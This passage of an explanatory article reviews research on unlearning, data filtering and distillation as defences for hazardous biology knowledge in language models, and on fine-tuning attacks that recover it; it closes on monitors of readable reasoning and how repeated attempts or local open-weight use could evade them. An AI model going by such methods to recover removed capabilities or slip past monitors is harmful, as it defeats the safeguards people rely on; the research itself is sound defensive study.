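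The experiment used three runs for each version, and those runs differed only in the order of the training questions. It used one training budget, one learning rate and plain gradient descent, whereas most fine-tuning uses optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight. It also trained on multiple-choice questions, so the models could learn the test's patterns as well as biology. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text for over 30 times as many steps, and Rosati and colleagues didn't repeat it.

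The paper's introduction nevertheless calls the earlier resistance "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the choice of weights used to represent the model. The results don't justify a claim that broad. Later, the paper more cautiously restricts the conclusion to "these runs and budget". It also describes its main result as a limit on certification and accepts that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack. The mathematical argument for that limit doesn't depend on the experiment with the 6.9-billion-weight models.

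In a smaller experiment, the attacker could choose among three learning rates. Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a small language model from Google, to classify news, then unlearned two of the four categories. Re-expressing one unlearned model cut its recovery time from 280 updates to 25. But both versions recovered fastest at the highest of the three rates, so a higher rate might have narrowed the difference.

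Suppression also slowed the attack on the original, unaccelerated models. They took 252 updates on average to recover, while a pretrained model that had never learned the classification task took only 75, so slower relearning again didn't mean that the model had less to recover. The comparison is rough because the pretrained model was much worse at the two retained categories.

### Could this explain the distilled students?

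Rosati and colleagues didn't test distilled models, so applying their result to distilled models is an inference. In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Bruce Lee says the fresh student relearns slowly because it never built the structure behind the capability. Some of the difference between the oracle's two students might instead come from how their weights are arranged. Only one was pretrained before distillation, so their layers could have ended up on different scales despite the same outputs.

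The fresh student and the oracle were both trained from random weights with similar settings, so their weights may be arranged similarly. If so, they would relearn at similar speeds under either explanation, and the student's resemblance to the oracle doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The student with the reference model's weights relearned faster at all ten learning rates, the highest of which was 1,000 times the lowest. This is some evidence that arrangement is not the whole cause, because if it only changed overall learning speed, adjusting the learning rate should compensate for it. However, if the arrangement speeds up some layers and slows down others, no single learning rate can correct for it.

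The unlearned facts that Deeb and Roger recovered are better evidence that knowledge can remain in old weights, because their attack didn't supply those facts and weights that only make learning faster couldn't have produced them. But this finding concerns unlearned models in general, and doesn't show how much of the gap between the oracle's two students comes from remaining knowledge.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could make many versions of each student with different weights but the same outputs. They would attack each version over a wide range of learning rates and compare the fastest recovery they found for each student. If the gap between students closed, the arrangement of the weights would be the likely cause. If the gap remained after a thorough search, the old weights probably contained something useful that the fresh student lacked.

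No such search is guaranteed to find the fastest version. One could also use a training method that depends much less on how the weights are arranged, such as natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's predictions. Rosati and colleagues leave attacks of this kind as an open question.

A test like Deeb and Roger's would be a second check. The reference model would learn a set of unrelated, invented facts, and both students would learn from an oracle that had not been trained on them. If a student recovered half of the facts after fine-tuning on the other half, it must have kept the recovered half in its weights.

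### Working it out or looking it up

A model may not need to relearn an answer if it can work it out. The arithmetic oracle never learned that 7 × 8 is 56, but it could add. A more capable model with the same gap could add seven 8s and get 56 without any change to its weights. Relearning tests that require an immediate answer don't measure this ability.

How much of a gap a model can fill by reasoning depends on what is missing. It can work out a product by repeated addition, and perhaps derive a missing step in a method from general principles. It can't derive the result of an experiment that could have gone either way, but it might find that result in a document.

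O'Brien and colleagues tested the second possibility with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract with the question, so they could still read and use facts they hadn't memorized. Adding circuit breaking made filtered models worse at this, though no defence withstood a combination of fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. It could still help by explaining the material or combining several sources.

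They also suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies. A model can be toxic, for example, without any particular fact from the removed documents. In their tests, variants of a model that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

Lee thinks a gap in a model's knowledge remains useful even if the model can reason around it. The model would have to work through the missing steps, and monitors could detect this as long as models reason in readable text. Others have objected that if monitors keep stopping such attempts, one may eventually go undetected. When the weights are public, someone can also run the model on their own computer without a monitor.
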